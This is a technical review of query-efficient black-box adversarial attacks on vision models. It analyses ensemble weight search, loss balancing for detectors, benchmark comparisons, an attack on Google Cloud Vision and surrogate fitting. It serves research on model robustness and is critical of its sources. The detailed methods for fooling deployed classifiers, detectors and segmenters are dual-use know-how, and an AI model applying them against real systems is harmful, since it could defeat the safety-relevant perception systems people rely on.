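The published algorithm also gives PGD a starting perturbation and carries the better perturbation forward along with its weights. This suggests that each new run continues from the best perturbation so far instead of restarting from the original image. If so, an image from the first round has had 20 PGD steps and one from the second round has had 30. A later query may therefore succeed because of the extra steps, the new weights, or both.

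Changing one weight at a time lets the attacker use each measurement right away, whereas measuring the slopes for all 20 weights would take 40 queries before the first update. Cai and colleagues report that single-weight updates achieved success rates as good as updates along the full gradient. The method works only if the victim model returns scores.

### A linear example

An invented example with three pixel values and two surrogates shows what the weights can and can't do. Suppose all the losses are linear. The surrogates' gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the victim's is (0.8, 0.2, 0.566), which has a length of 1. The attacker moves the image a fixed distance against the weighted sum of the surrogates' gradients. The fall in the victim's loss is then proportional to the cosine between that sum and the victim's gradient:

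cos = (0.8·w_1 + 0.2·w_2) / √(w_1² + w_2²)

Equal weights give 0.5/0.707 = 0.707. Raising the first weight by 0.1 gives 0.743, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.656. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect these values because it changes only the length of the weighted sum, not its direction. The attacker keeps the higher weight and moves to the second surrogate. The table shows six rounds of the search with η = 0.1.

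| Queries so far | Move kept | Weights after rescaling | Cosine with the victim's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 3 | First weight up | 0.545, 0.455 | 0.743 |
| 5 | Second weight down | 0.606, 0.394 | 0.780 |
| 7 | First weight up | 0.642, 0.358 | 0.796 |
| 9 | Second weight down | 0.713, 0.287 | 0.817 |
| 11 | First weight up | 0.739, 0.261 | 0.821 |
| 13 | Second weight down | 0.821, 0.179 | 0.824 |

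The best possible weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a cosine of 0.825. Further queries cannot improve on that, because the third entry of the victim's gradient accounts for 32% of its squared length and both surrogates' gradients are zero there. The 0.825 is ρ in the earlier formula for searching within a subspace, where ρ is the cosine between the victim's gradient and the best direction in the subspace.

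The weights also have to be non-negative, which can lower the limit further. If the victim's gradient were (0.8, −0.2, 0.566), the best direction in the plane of the two surrogate gradients would still have a cosine of 0.825, but reaching it would require a negative weight on the second surrogate. The attacker would have to settle for a cosine of 0.8 by putting all the weight on the first.

If the image had only three pixel values, an image-space search would easily outperform a search over weights, because six queries would be enough to measure all three slopes of the victim's loss and give a cosine of 1.

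### How much is there to gain from reweighting?

If the surrogates start with equal weights and their gradients are perpendicular and equally long, slightly increasing one surrogate's weight helps when the cosine between its gradient and the victim's is above the ensemble's average. In the example, the first surrogate's cosine is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, so increasing its weight helps. The gain from reweighting therefore depends on how much the surrogates' cosines differ.

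Suppose 20 surrogates have perpendicular gradients of equal length. One of them has a cosine of 0.2 with the victim's gradient, and the other 19 have cosines of 0.1. Equal weights give a combined cosine of 0.470. Raising the best surrogate's weight by 0.005 increases this to 0.472. The best possible weights would increase it to 0.480, so even a perfect search would add only 2% to the fall in the victim's loss.

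Reweighting could add much more if one surrogate were far better than the rest. If one surrogate has a cosine of 0.5 and each of the others has 0.05, equal weights give 0.32 and the best weights give 0.55. But the best weights favor the good surrogate over each of the others by ten to one, and steps of 0.005 can't reach that ratio in 50 queries. So on linear losses, with the settings Cai and colleagues chose, weight search would improve only slightly on an equal-weight attack.

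### What changes on real networks

PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the weighted gradient. In the three-pixel example, this gradient is (w_1, w_2, 0), so its signs are (1, 1, 0) whenever both weights are positive. Every such pair of weights would produce the same perturbation, with a cosine of 0.707, so adjusting them would not help.

On real images, the surrogates' gradients overlap at nearly every pixel value and often disagree about its sign. The sign of the weighted sum then depends on the weights and the sizes of the entries. If one surrogate has an entry of 3 and another has −2, equal weights give a positive sum, which turns negative once the first weight falls below 0.4. A small change in the weights therefore changes the sign only where the weighted entries nearly cancel.

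We can estimate the number of such entries for the first PGD step. Suppose again that the 20 gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and that their entries are roughly normally distributed. Raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.055 and lowering it to 0.045 gives two weighted sums that point 2.5 degrees apart. Their signs differ at about 1.4% of positions, or roughly 2,100 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Fewer signs would flip with near-identical surrogates, because their gradients would be more alike.

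This is also why η can't be arbitrarily small. If a change in w is too small to flip any signs, PGD returns the same image for both copies, and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries. The derivative ∂x*/∂w_n in the chain rule above is zero almost everywhere for sign steps, so the attacker has to measure a finite difference across a step large enough to change the image.

The networks' nonlinearity can enlarge these small differences. After the first step, the two copies of the attack have slightly different images, so the surrogates' gradients also differ slightly. Those gradients determine the next step, and so on for ten steps. The victim's loss is also nonlinear. Two perturbations that differ in a small share of their pixel values can fall on opposite sides of the victim's decision boundary if both are close to it. An equal-weight attack that has just failed against the victim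 may well be close to that boundary, since it has already fooled most or all of the surrogates.

The surrogates' span is also a less strict limit on real networks. PGD recomputes the gradients at every step, so a ten-step attack on 20 surrogates uses 200 gradients, taken at ten different images. Replacing a vector's entries with their signs also generally changes its direction, which moves the perturbation outside the space these gradients span. If the entries are normally distributed, the cosine between the original vector and the sign vector is about 0.8.

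Neither change lets the attacker alter the image freely. If every run of PGD starts from the original image, each set of weights leads to exactly one perturbation. The 20 weights sum to 1, so they have 19 degrees of freedom, and the perturbations they can produce are a tiny part of what the budget allows. If none of those perturbations fools the victim, a longer search over the weights won't help. Continuing from earlier perturbations makes more of them reachable, but they still come only from the surrogates' gradients.

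### A map of the victim's loss

With three surrogates, the weights have two degrees of freedom, so a two-dimensional plot can show every combination. Cai and colleagues draw a triangle in which each corner puts all the weight on one surrogate. Points along an edge split the weight between two surrogates, and the centre weights all three equally. They colour each point by the victim's loss on the image that PGD produces with those weights, from blue for low to red for high.

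In the example that introduces the method, the loss is high at the centre of the triangle and falls towards the third surrogate's corner. The weights start at a third each, move to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and end at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The victim's loss drops from 1.5 to −2.5, and its label changes from "butterfly" to "primate" on the sixth query.

The picture exaggerates how far the search moves. With η = 0.005, taking one of three weights from 0.33 to 0.8 would need about 240 rounds, or roughly 480 queries, even if the attacker raised the same weight every time. Covering that distance in six queries would take much larger steps than the main experiments use. In those experiments, the weights stay close to the centre of a 19-dimensional version of the triangle.

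Maps like this also show how the choice of surrogates affects the search. Three near-copies of the same network would give almost the same perturbation at every point, and the whole triangle would have about the same colour. Cai and colleagues therefore stress the need for a diverse ensemble, which gives the search different perturbations to choose from.

Cai and colleagues describe their search space as dense with perturbations that fool the victim model. That density would make the search easy but also less important, since an attacker could find a successful perturbation by trying a few sets of weights at random.

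### Surrogates with very different losses

The starting weights matter more when the surrogates' losses are on different scales. ImageNet classifiers mostly have similar losses, so 1/N is a reasonable start. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) extended weight search to object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object in an image, and to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Equal weights worked badly for the detectors.

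Different detectors have different training losses. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and its loss includes a term for the proposals. YOLOv3 locates and classifies objects in one pass, so its loss has no such term. In targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. If both losses have equal weights in the sum, PGD mainly lowers YOLOv3's loss and does little to lower Faster R-CNN's.

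Cai, Tan and Asif correct this with weight balancing. Before running PGD, they set each surrogate's weight in inverse proportion to its loss on the original image x:

α_i = Σ_j L_j(f_j(x), y*) / ( N · L_i(f_i(x), y*) )

The weights α_i don't sum to 1 here. Each is the ensemble's average loss divided by surrogate i's loss, so every weighted loss equals that average. With losses of 60 and 1, for example, the weights are 0.508 and 30.5, and both weighted losses are 30.5. Sign steps depend only on the ratio between the weights, so scaling them to sum to 1, as 0.016 and 0.984, gives the same result.

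Balancing uses only the surrogates, so it needs no queries. Weight search then starts from the balanced weights and changes them one at a time, as in BASES. Cai, Tan and Asif tested the two parts separately, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as the surrogates and five other detectors as victims. The goal was to make each victim detect a chosen wrong object in place of a real one. The table gives success rates on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels and at most five queries. The last column gives the average across the five victims.

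| | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27.9% | 91.5% | 9.8% |
| Weight search only | 61.4% | 99.4% | 24.2% |
| Balancing only | 71.1% | 85.7% | 27.9% |
| Balancing and weight search | 86.0% | 96.9% | 48.7% |

With equal weights, the attack fooled YOLOv3 far more often than Faster R-CNN. Balancing lowered the success rate on YOLOv3 by a few percentage points, raised it on Faster R-CNN by 43, and nearly tripled it on the victims. Balancing alone did slightly better on average than weight search from equal weights, which Cai, Tan and Asif treat as equivalent to the original BASES. Combining balancing with weight search worked best, so the search seems to provide a benefit that balancing doesn't.

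The result doesn't depend on YOLOv3. When Cai, Tan and Asif replaced it with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, and raised the budget to 20 levels, equal weights fooled Faster R-CNN on only 8.5% of images. Balancing the weights raised this to 68.0%. It also raised the success rate on Deformable DETR from 69.5% to 80.5%, although that network's share of the weight had presumably fallen.

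An earlier attack on detectors used a fixed ratio, weighting Faster R-CNN's loss four times as heavily as YOLOv3's. Cai, Tan and Asif argue that this ratio was too small, which is consistent with a 60-fold difference in the losses. Their formula also adapts the ratio to each image and target.

Balancing equalises the surrogates' losses, but PGD follows the gradients, which may still differ in size. If one loss is a multiple of another, dividing by the loss makes the gradients comparable too. If one loss is large for some other reason, such as a constant term that the attack can't change, the formula gives that surrogate too little weight. The losses are also balanced only at the original image, because PGD may lower one much faster than another. Dividing each surrogate's gradient by its length at each step would be a more direct correction.

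Cai, Tan and Asif report that balancing had a smaller effect for segmentation, where all of the surrogates used the same cross-entropy loss, with values in a similar range. Similar loss ranges probably also explain why weight search on ImageNet classifiers worked without balancing.

### The attacker's computing bill

Every query in weight search requires a complete PGD attack on the ensemble. With 20 surrogates and ten steps, that means 200 gradient computations for each image sent to the victim. Cai and colleagues measured the time on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card:

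| Surrogates | Seconds per query | Seconds per surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

The time is roughly proportional to the number of surrogates. The lower figure for four may mean that the smallest ensemble contained faster networks. At 18 seconds per query, an attack that succeeds on the third query takes just under a minute, and one that uses all 50 queries takes 15 minutes. Attacking 1,000 images at three queries each would take 15 hours on the card. The Square Attack needs no surrogate gradients, so it uses very little computing time between queries.

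Newer hardware and smaller ensembles reduce the time per query. On an RTX 3090, Cai, Tan and Asif needed 0.5 seconds per query with two object detectors and 1 second with five, for images of 375 × 500 pixels. For segmentation, a query took 2.5 seconds with two surrogates and 5.5 seconds with five, on larger images of 512 × 1,024 pixels. An attacker with several GPUs could also compute the surrogates' gradients in parallel, or prepare the two images of a round at the same time.

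Using four of the 20 surrogates at each PGD step, as in the selective attack described earlier, would further reduce computation. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* reports that such a selection gave 8.5% higher transferability than existing attacks at the same efficiency. In a weight search, if the two PGD runs in a round used different random selections, their images would differ for reasons unrelated to the weight under test, and with η = 0.005 those differences could easily exceed the weight's effect. Using the same selections for both runs would avoid this problem.

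## How many queries does weight search need, and on which targets?

Cai and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2022 on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs from a competition on adversarial attacks. The targeted attacks used the target label supplied with each image. Weight search used 20 surrogates, an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels and at most 50 queries per image. The rival methods had the same ℓ∞ budget but could use up to 500 queries.

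### ImageNet classifiers

The first table covers targeted attacks on three victims. Each cell gives the mean number of queries, then the success rate.

| Targeted | Search dimension | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 7,500 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| ODS | 1,000 | 261; 49.0% | 266; 49.7% | 270; 42.7% |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92; 89.2% | 70; 90.5% | 100; 85.1% |
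| GFCS | 1,000 | 101; 89.1% | 76; 95.2% | 86; 92.9% |
| Weight search | 20 | 3.0; 95.9% | 1.8; 99.4% | 1.8; 99.7% |

Cai and colleagues summarise this as at least 30 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods. The means cover successful attacks only, as the reported spread shows. Weight search failed on 4.1% of the images with VGG-19. If the average had included those images at 50 queries each, the standard deviation would be at least 9.5, but the paper reports 5.4. The same check gives the same answer for the rivals. Counting each failure as 500 queries changes the picture most on VGG-19:

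| Mean queries, failures counted as 500 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 383 | 384 | 402 |
| TREMBA | 136 | 111 | 160 |
| GFCS | 144 | 96 | 115 |
| Weight search | 23 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

With this correction, weight search's lead over the best rival shrinks from 31-fold to about sixfold on VGG-19, from 39-fold to 20-fold on DenseNet-121, and from 48-fold to 35-fold on ResNeXt-50. The correction puts weight search at a disadvantage because it counts 500 queries for attacks that stopped at 50.

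In untargeted attacks there is much less left to save:

| Untargeted | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 156; 93.5% | 164; 92.9% | 166; 92.5% |
| ODS | 38; 99.9% | 52; 99.0% | 54; 98.4% |
| TREMBA | 2.4; 99.7% | 5.9; 99.5% | 7.5; 98.9% |
| GFCS | 14; 100% | 16; 99.9% | 15; 99.7% |
| Weight search | 1.2; 99.8% | 1.2; 99.9% | 1.2; 100% |

TREMBA needs only one to six more queries than weight search. GFCS needs 13 to 15 more on average, though the GFCS paper reports medians of four and six queries on two similar networks with a single surrogate. Some of the successes may also have required no attack, because the ImageNet networks in these experiments correctly classify only 89.1% of the unaltered images on average. Unless the researchers removed the misclassified images, about a tenth of the images counted as fooled from the start.

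### What each method had to work with

Training a separate TREMBA generator for each of the competition's target labels would have taken a great deal of computation, so Cai and colleagues tested the generators that Huang and Zhang had already trained, using six target classes. TREMBA and weight search therefore had different target labels, and it isn't clear which set was harder.

Weight search also used more surrogates: 20 networks, compared with the four on which Huang and Zhang trained TREMBA's generators. The larger ensemble included close relatives of every victim: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. Only VGG-19 had a close relative among TREMBA's four. When Cai and colleagues cut their ensemble to four networks of the same designs as TREMBA's, weight search still beat TREMBA at low query counts, but they acknowledge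 that TREMBA can reach a higher success rate with more queries. The gap between 3 queries and 92 therefore reflects both a different search and a much better set of surrogates.

GFCS is the fairer comparison because it had all 20 surrogates. It was designed for an ℓ2 budget, so Cai and colleagues adapted it to ℓ∞ and tried six step sizes to find the best. They also ran both methods under the original ℓ2 budget. GFCS performed about as well there as under ℓ∞, and weight search kept its lead, so poor retuning probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper describes no such tuning for ODS and P-RGF, and both depend heavily on their settings, as the experiments with longer steps showed.

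The two attacks still differ in local computation. A GFCS attack with 101 queries computes at most about 100 surrogate gradients, while weight search computes 600 for three queries. Cai and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over GFCS to using every surrogate in every query.

An attacker able to compute 600 gradients could also submit an ensemble perturbation first and then continue with GFCS. Cai and colleagues tested only one such combination, the hybrid with the Square Attack described earlier. It reached 64.7% on VGG-19 and 84.3% on ResNeXt-50, well below weight search, but the Square Attack does not use the surrogates after the first query fails. Suya and colleagues class weight search as a hybrid of transfer and query attacks. By their standard of equal attacker knowledge, GFCS with an ensemble start would have been a stronger test.

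The surrogates and victims share training data, so the absolute query counts are optimistic for an attacker facing an unfamiliar model. The overlap has less effect on how weight search and GFCS rank, because both methods used the same surrogates.

### Easy and hard target labels

The competition's target labels were already difficult. DenseNet-121 gave them an average probability of about 0.000009 on the original images. Cai and colleagues compared them with the easiest target for each image (the class with the second-highest probability) and the hardest (the class with the lowest). Each test used 100 images.

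| Target label | Average original probability | Success rate | Mean queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Competition's choice | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Hardest | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

The method evidently doesn't depend on easy target labels. The median was one query in all three rows, so at least half of the successful attacks never changed the weights. With the easiest labels, only two of 100 images needed a second query. The three failures in the last row used all 50 queries, and including them would raise the mean from 2.2 to about 3.6.

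The victim's original score for the target class matters little here because most of the progress toward an unlikely class happens on the attacker's own computer. A class that DenseNet-121 ranks last for an image probably also gets a low score from the surrogates, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201, and PGD can follow their gradients for ten steps without querying the victim.

### TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, Cai and colleagues compared weight search with Simulator Attack, an earlier method that uses several surrogates to train a stand-in for the victim. They copied its set-up of 16 surrogates from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families and three victims (DenseNet-121 and two versions of ResNeXt-101). The table gives the range of mean queries and success rates across the victims.

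| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 4,625–4,959; 88–89% | 1,306–2,104; 45–74% |
| Bandits | 2,724–3,550; 72–85% | 964–1,737; 94–99% |
| Simulator Attack | 1,959–2,558; 84–90% | 811–1,445; 97–99% |
| Weight search | 1.5–2.0; 100% | 1.0; 100% |

On one victim, Simulator Attack needed 1,279 times as many queries as weight search. Ratios this large are due more to the test conditions than to the search. An untargeted attack with a mean of 1.0 queries hardly ever changes its weights, so it is effectively a plain transfer attack with 16 surrogates. The surrogates and victims came from the same earlier project and had the same training data. The targeted budget was also generous, since it allowed a root-mean-square change of about 10.6 levels on 64 × 64 pixel images, compared with 8 levels in the ℓ2 experiments on ImageNet.

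Simulator Attack used the same kind of surrogates but still needed about 2,000 queries in targeted attacks, so it is a poor way to use them, at least when they resemble the victim this closely.

### Victims that return only a label

Weight search needs scores, so for hard-label victims Cai and colleagues ran the search against a different model, VGG-19, using its scores. They continued the search after the attack had succeeded and stored every perturbation. They then tried the stored perturbations in order on six other classifiers, using only the top label to check whether one had worked.

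On 100 images with target labels, this fooled MobileNetV2, ResNet-34, ConvNeXt-Base, EfficientNet-B2 and a RegNet almost every time. It was less successful on ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, where the first stored perturbation worked on 18% of the images and the whole series on 63%. Only one of the 20 surrogates, ViT-B-16, is a vision transformer, and Cai and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the difference in architecture.

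The query counts are far lower than those of the hard-label attacks described earlier, but the Boundary Attack and its relatives use each label to choose the next perturbation. Here the attacker prepares all the perturbations in advance, so the victim's answers don't affect them. The experiment therefore measures repeated transfer attempts, with weights that suit VGG-19 rather than the victim.

The success rate on ViT-L-16 is modest, but it more than tripled without any adaptation to the victim. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts, and some from the extra PGD steps in later rounds. An improvement over the first query in the score-based experiments therefore doesn't by itself prove that the victim's scores guided the search to better weights.

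### Google Cloud Vision

Cai and colleagues also tested their method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and full list of labels they didn't know. They made untargeted attacks on 100 images that the service had labelled correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12 levels. The attacks succeeded on 91% of the images with a mean of 2.9 queries. Huang and Zhang had reported about eight queries for TREMBA in a similar experiment.

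The criterion for success was loose, because any change in the top label counted. The service usually returns about ten labels per image from a very broad vocabulary of objects, places, activities and animals, and several can be true at once. If the top label of a photograph changed from "dog" to "mammal", the attack would count as a success even though the new label was also correct. Untargeted success rates on ImageNet classifiers aren't comparable with this one, because ImageNet has a fixed list of classes and one correct answer per image.

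Random noise of the same strength would have been a useful control, because it might also reorder labels with similar scores. Without that control, the 91% is an upper limit on the share of images that the service misread because of the attack. The experiment does show that perturbations built on public ImageNet models affect a system with different labels and an unknown design. The service may have changed since the experiment in 2022.

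### Making objects vanish from a detector's output

Making an object detector miss an object is a comparatively easy goal. Cai and colleagues attacked 100 photographs of stop signs from COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, and counted an attack as successful if the victim no longer detected the sign. They set an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels and a limit of 50 queries. The attacker adjusted the weights using the victim's confidence in the stop sign as feedback.

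With five surrogate detectors, the attack made the sign vanish on 100% of the images for RetinaNet and 99% for both RepPoints and Deformable DETR, using 2.0 to 2.1 queries on average. With two surrogates, it needed about eight queries and succeeded on 74% to 86% of the images. The attack did not use the weight balancing that the 2023 paper introduced. A vanishing attack resembles an untargeted attack on a classifier because it can succeed by disrupting one object's features in any way.

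Cai, Tan and Asif later compared their version of weight search with two query-based attacks on detectors, PRFA and GARSDC. All three targeted the detector ATSS, whose mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 on unaltered images. PRFA reduced it to 0.20 with 3,500 queries, and GARSDC reduced it to 0.04 with 1,837. Weight search reduced it to 0.00 with ten queries, though it again relied on five trained detectors as surrogates.

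### Changing what a detector sees

Targeted attacks on detectors are harder. Cai, Tan and Asif used 500 images from Pascal VOC and 500 from COCO, each containing two to six objects. In each image they picked one object at random and tried to make the victim detect a chosen object that wasn't there. The attack succeeded if the new label appeared in a box whose intersection over union with the original object's region exceeded 30%.

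The main baseline was a context-aware attack from an earlier paper. It tries up to five attack plans in turn, submitting one image per plan, and the plans account for which objects appear together in a scene. Both methods were therefore allowed five queries, and both used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five victim models, at ℓ∞ budgets of 10, 20 and 30 levels.

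| | VOC: 10; 20; 30 | COCO: 10; 20; 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware attack | 27.2; 43.2; 49.4 | 15.5; 27.8; 32.2 |
| Weight search only | 24.2; 38.7; 48.0 | 15.0; 24.6; 31.0 |
| Balancing only | 27.9; 43.0; 48.0 | 16.0; 26.5; 31.4 |
| Balancing and weight search | 48.7; 67.3; 76.1 | 30.6; 49.7; 57.6 |

On its own, weight search from equal weights does slightly worse than the context-aware attack at every budget on both datasets. Balancing the surrogates' losses without any feedback does about as well as the context-aware attack while submitting one image instead of five. Combining balancing with weight search works clearly better than either alone.

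The context-aware attack uses the fixed four-to-one weighting mentioned earlier. Balanced weights might have improved it as much as they improved weight search, but Cai, Tan and Asif didn't report that test.

The last two rows give a like-for-like estimate of how much the queries help. On VOC, up to four further queries raise the success rate by 21 percentage points at the smallest budget and by 28 at the largest. Most of the gain comes in the first two rounds, and the curve flattens before ten queries.

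Without feedback from the victim, an attack can achieve some of the success of weight search by choosing its single attempt more carefully. The zero-query attack, from another paper, uses one surrogate to estimate which plan is most likely to work and submits only that plan. At a budget of 20 levels on VOC, it succeeded on 44% to 53% of images against three of the five victims. Against the same three, the balanced pair of surrogates succeeded on 41% to 50% before any weight search and 67% to 74% after it. The zero-query figures come from that attack's own paper, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

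### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attack on it can partly succeed. The usual measure is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the area that both the prediction and the correct map assign to that class is divided by the area that either assigns to it, and the results are averaged over the classes. An untargeted attacker tries to push the mIoU towards zero.

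Cai, Tan and Asif attacked two designs, PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with either a ResNet-50 or a deeper ResNet-101 backbone, the network that extracts features for the rest of the model. The ℓ∞ budget was 8 levels, and all six surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones. The baseline was the dynamic scale attack, a transfer method for segmentation that used one surrogate, DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, and no feedback. The table averages the mIoU of the two ResNet-101 victims. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes.

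| | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| Dynamic scale attack | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Six surrogates, no weight search | 4.9% | 24.5% |
| Six surrogates, 20 queries | 1.3% | 17.8% |
| Six ResNet-101 surrogates, no weight search | not reported | 12.4% |
| Six ResNet-101 surrogates, 20 queries | not reported | 3.7% |

On Cityscapes, the ensemble beats the dynamic scale attack even without queries, but on Pascal VOC it does worse than that attack even with 20 queries and six surrogates to the attack's one. Replacing the surrogates' backbones with the victim's lowers the mIoU by 12 points without any queries, while 20 queries on the original ensemble lower it by only 7. Weight search also works better after this change, cutting the remaining mIoU by 70% instead of 27%, so queries help most when the ensemble already contains something close to the victim.

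Weight search gave larger gains on targeted attacks. For each Cityscapes image, the attacker took the region of the most common class, often road or building, and tried to make the model label all of it as the class it had scored lowest there. With five surrogates and no weight search, 52% of the region's pixels changed to the target class on PSPNet with ResNet-50, and 24% on PSPNet with ResNet-101. After 20 queries, these rose to 93% and 69%.

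Victims with backbones of a different kind were more resistant at first, and here the effect of the queries varied widely:

| Pixels changed to the chosen class | No weight search | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| FCN with MobileNetV2 | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| FCN with ResNeSt | 3.1% | 34.6% |
| PSPNet with MobileNetV2 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| PSPNet with ResNeSt | 8.3% | 60.4% |

These are the strongest results for weight search on unfamiliar victims, although they are far from complete success. Segmentation also suits the search because small changes in the weights can change the labels of a few more pixels at a time, and the attacker can see this progress in the loss, whereas a classifier has only one label to change.

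An attack can use one ensemble to target two tasks at once. Cai, Tan and Asif confirmed that perturbations built on detectors hardly affect a segmentation network, and vice versa. They then combined two detectors and two segmentation networks in one ensemble and attacked RetinaNet and a PSPNet with the same image. At a budget of 10 levels, the success rate on each task was between 60% and 70%, close to the rates for separate attacks. At 20 levels, both rates exceeded 80%.

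### Are the queries needed?

Most of these experiments measure how much weight search improves on equal starting weights. But balancing showed for detectors that better starting weights can be found without queries. A more recent example for classifiers is *Perturbation Response-based Adaptive Ensemble Black-box Adversarial Attack Algorithm* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which changes the weights during the attack in response to the surrogates, not the victim.

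They argue that earlier adaptive methods judge a surrogate by its prediction error on the perturbed image, which mixes the effect of the perturbation with the surrogate's own weakness. Suppose a poor surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 on the original image and 0.25 after the attack, while a good one drops from 0.90 to 0.40. The poor surrogate ends with the larger error, a cross-entropy of 1.39 against 0.92, even though the perturbation lowered its probability by only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for the good one.

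Feng and colleagues instead compare each surrogate's outputs before and after the perturbation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

Here p and q are the class probabilities on the original and the perturbed image. If we treat all the wrong classes as one, the divergence in the example is 0.006 for the poor surrogate and 0.55 for the good one. The method sets the weights using this divergence and a measure of similarity across the ensemble. A second component changes the size of the perturbation at each pixel according to how well the surrogates' gradients agree there.

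On ImageNet, with two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, the new weights raised the average untargeted success rate of a plain ensemble attack from 27.1% to 40.8%. Adding the pixel-level component raised it to 50.6%. AdaEA, the earlier adaptive method, reached 43.9% on the same victims, more than the new weights alone. For detectors, the two methods were about equal. Feng and colleagues compare only with AdaEA in these tests, and the gains are for one set of surrogates, but a 14-point rise without any feedback is large enough to matter. When a query-based method is measured against an equal-weight start, its reported gain can include improvement that the attacker could have had without queries.

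*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether ensemble attacks need queries. It compares attacks reported to succeed often with few queries to baselines that never use the victim's answers to refine the perturbation. It describes the query-based attacks as the same two nested problems as in BASES. The 17 settings, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all use the same query limits and include surrogates that resemble the victim, surrogates that don't, and victims trained to resist attack.

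They conclude that existing methods don't carry over to the harder settings and that refinement by queries brings "little to no benefit". They also consider earlier evaluations systematically biased, because researchers tested these methods only under overly favourable conditions. The 2022 experiments fit that description in at least one respect, since every victim model in the main tables was closely related to a model in the ensemble.

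The finding fits untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, where weight search used 1.2 queries on average and had almost nothing to refine. It is harder to reconcile with targeted attacks on VGG-19, whose success rate rose from 54% on the first query to 96% within 50. A better transfer attack, such as one that runs more PGD steps on the same ensemble, might close much of that gap without feedback. The evidence that queries themselves help is stronger for detectors and segmentation, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Weight search added 21 to 28 points on VOC even after balancing, though Cai, Tan and Asif didn't compare it with the same number of attempts using randomly changed weights.

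## Can the surrogates be fitted to the victim instead?

Weight search chooses among the perturbations that a fixed set of surrogates can produce, so it helps little when no surrogate resembles the victim. The attacker can instead retrain the surrogates on the victim's outputs until they imitate it, then run an ordinary white-box attack on them.

This approach also uses more of the information in each response. A score-based victim with ten classes returns ten numbers per query, which weight search reduces to a single loss. An attacker who trains an imitation can use all ten, and reuse them when attacking other images. But a network has millions of parameters, and a few dozen responses can't determine most of them.

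### Three networks and three coefficients

Yuan and He (2021), in *Consistency-Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in Low-Dimensional Spaces*, call their version CSEA. They make three surrogates from an existing design, such as a ResNet, by adding random connections between layers and applying dropout. They then approximate the victim by a linear combination of the surrogates' outputs:

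Q(x) = a_1 Q_1(x) + a_2 Q_2(x) + a_3 Q_3(x)

Here Q_k(x) is the vector of class scores from surrogate k. The attacker chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared difference between Q and the victim's scores over all the images queried so far. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

a = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ y

The column y contains the victim's scores for every query. The matrix Φ contains the surrogates' scores for the same images, with one column per surrogate.

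Suppose there are two surrogates and three classes. On one image the surrogates return (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the victim returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the victim's scores exactly, after a single query. The same coefficients may fit the next image badly, because the victim isn't a mixture of the two surrogates.

The attacker therefore also retrains the surrogates. Each one learns to lower its own squared error on the queried images, plus a consistency loss that penalises disagreement:

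L_C = Σ_l Σ_{i≠j} ‖Q_i(x_l) − Q_j(x_l)‖²

The images x_l are extra perturbed copies of the original that the attacker never submits, so this loss needs no queries. If every surrogate matched the victim, they would all match one another, but three networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Consistency also makes the linear combination less useful, because as the surrogates' outputs become more alike, so do the columns of Φ, and the separate coefficients matter less.

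Yuan and He divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid, and each query perturbs only a random 15% of the blocks, about 38 of 256. The random masks give the surrogates more varied training examples. They also help the attacker judge which parts of the image matter, because the effects of neighbouring blocks are hard to separate when they all change together. CSEA makes a sensitivity map by adding up the size of the surrogates' gradients in each block over the masked attacks.

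If the perturbation built on the fitted combination fails, the attacker refines it block by block, starting with the most sensitive block. For each one, the attacker reverses the perturbation's sign, queries the victim, and keeps the change if it helps. This last stage is a search in image space, with two possible signs for each of 256 blocks.

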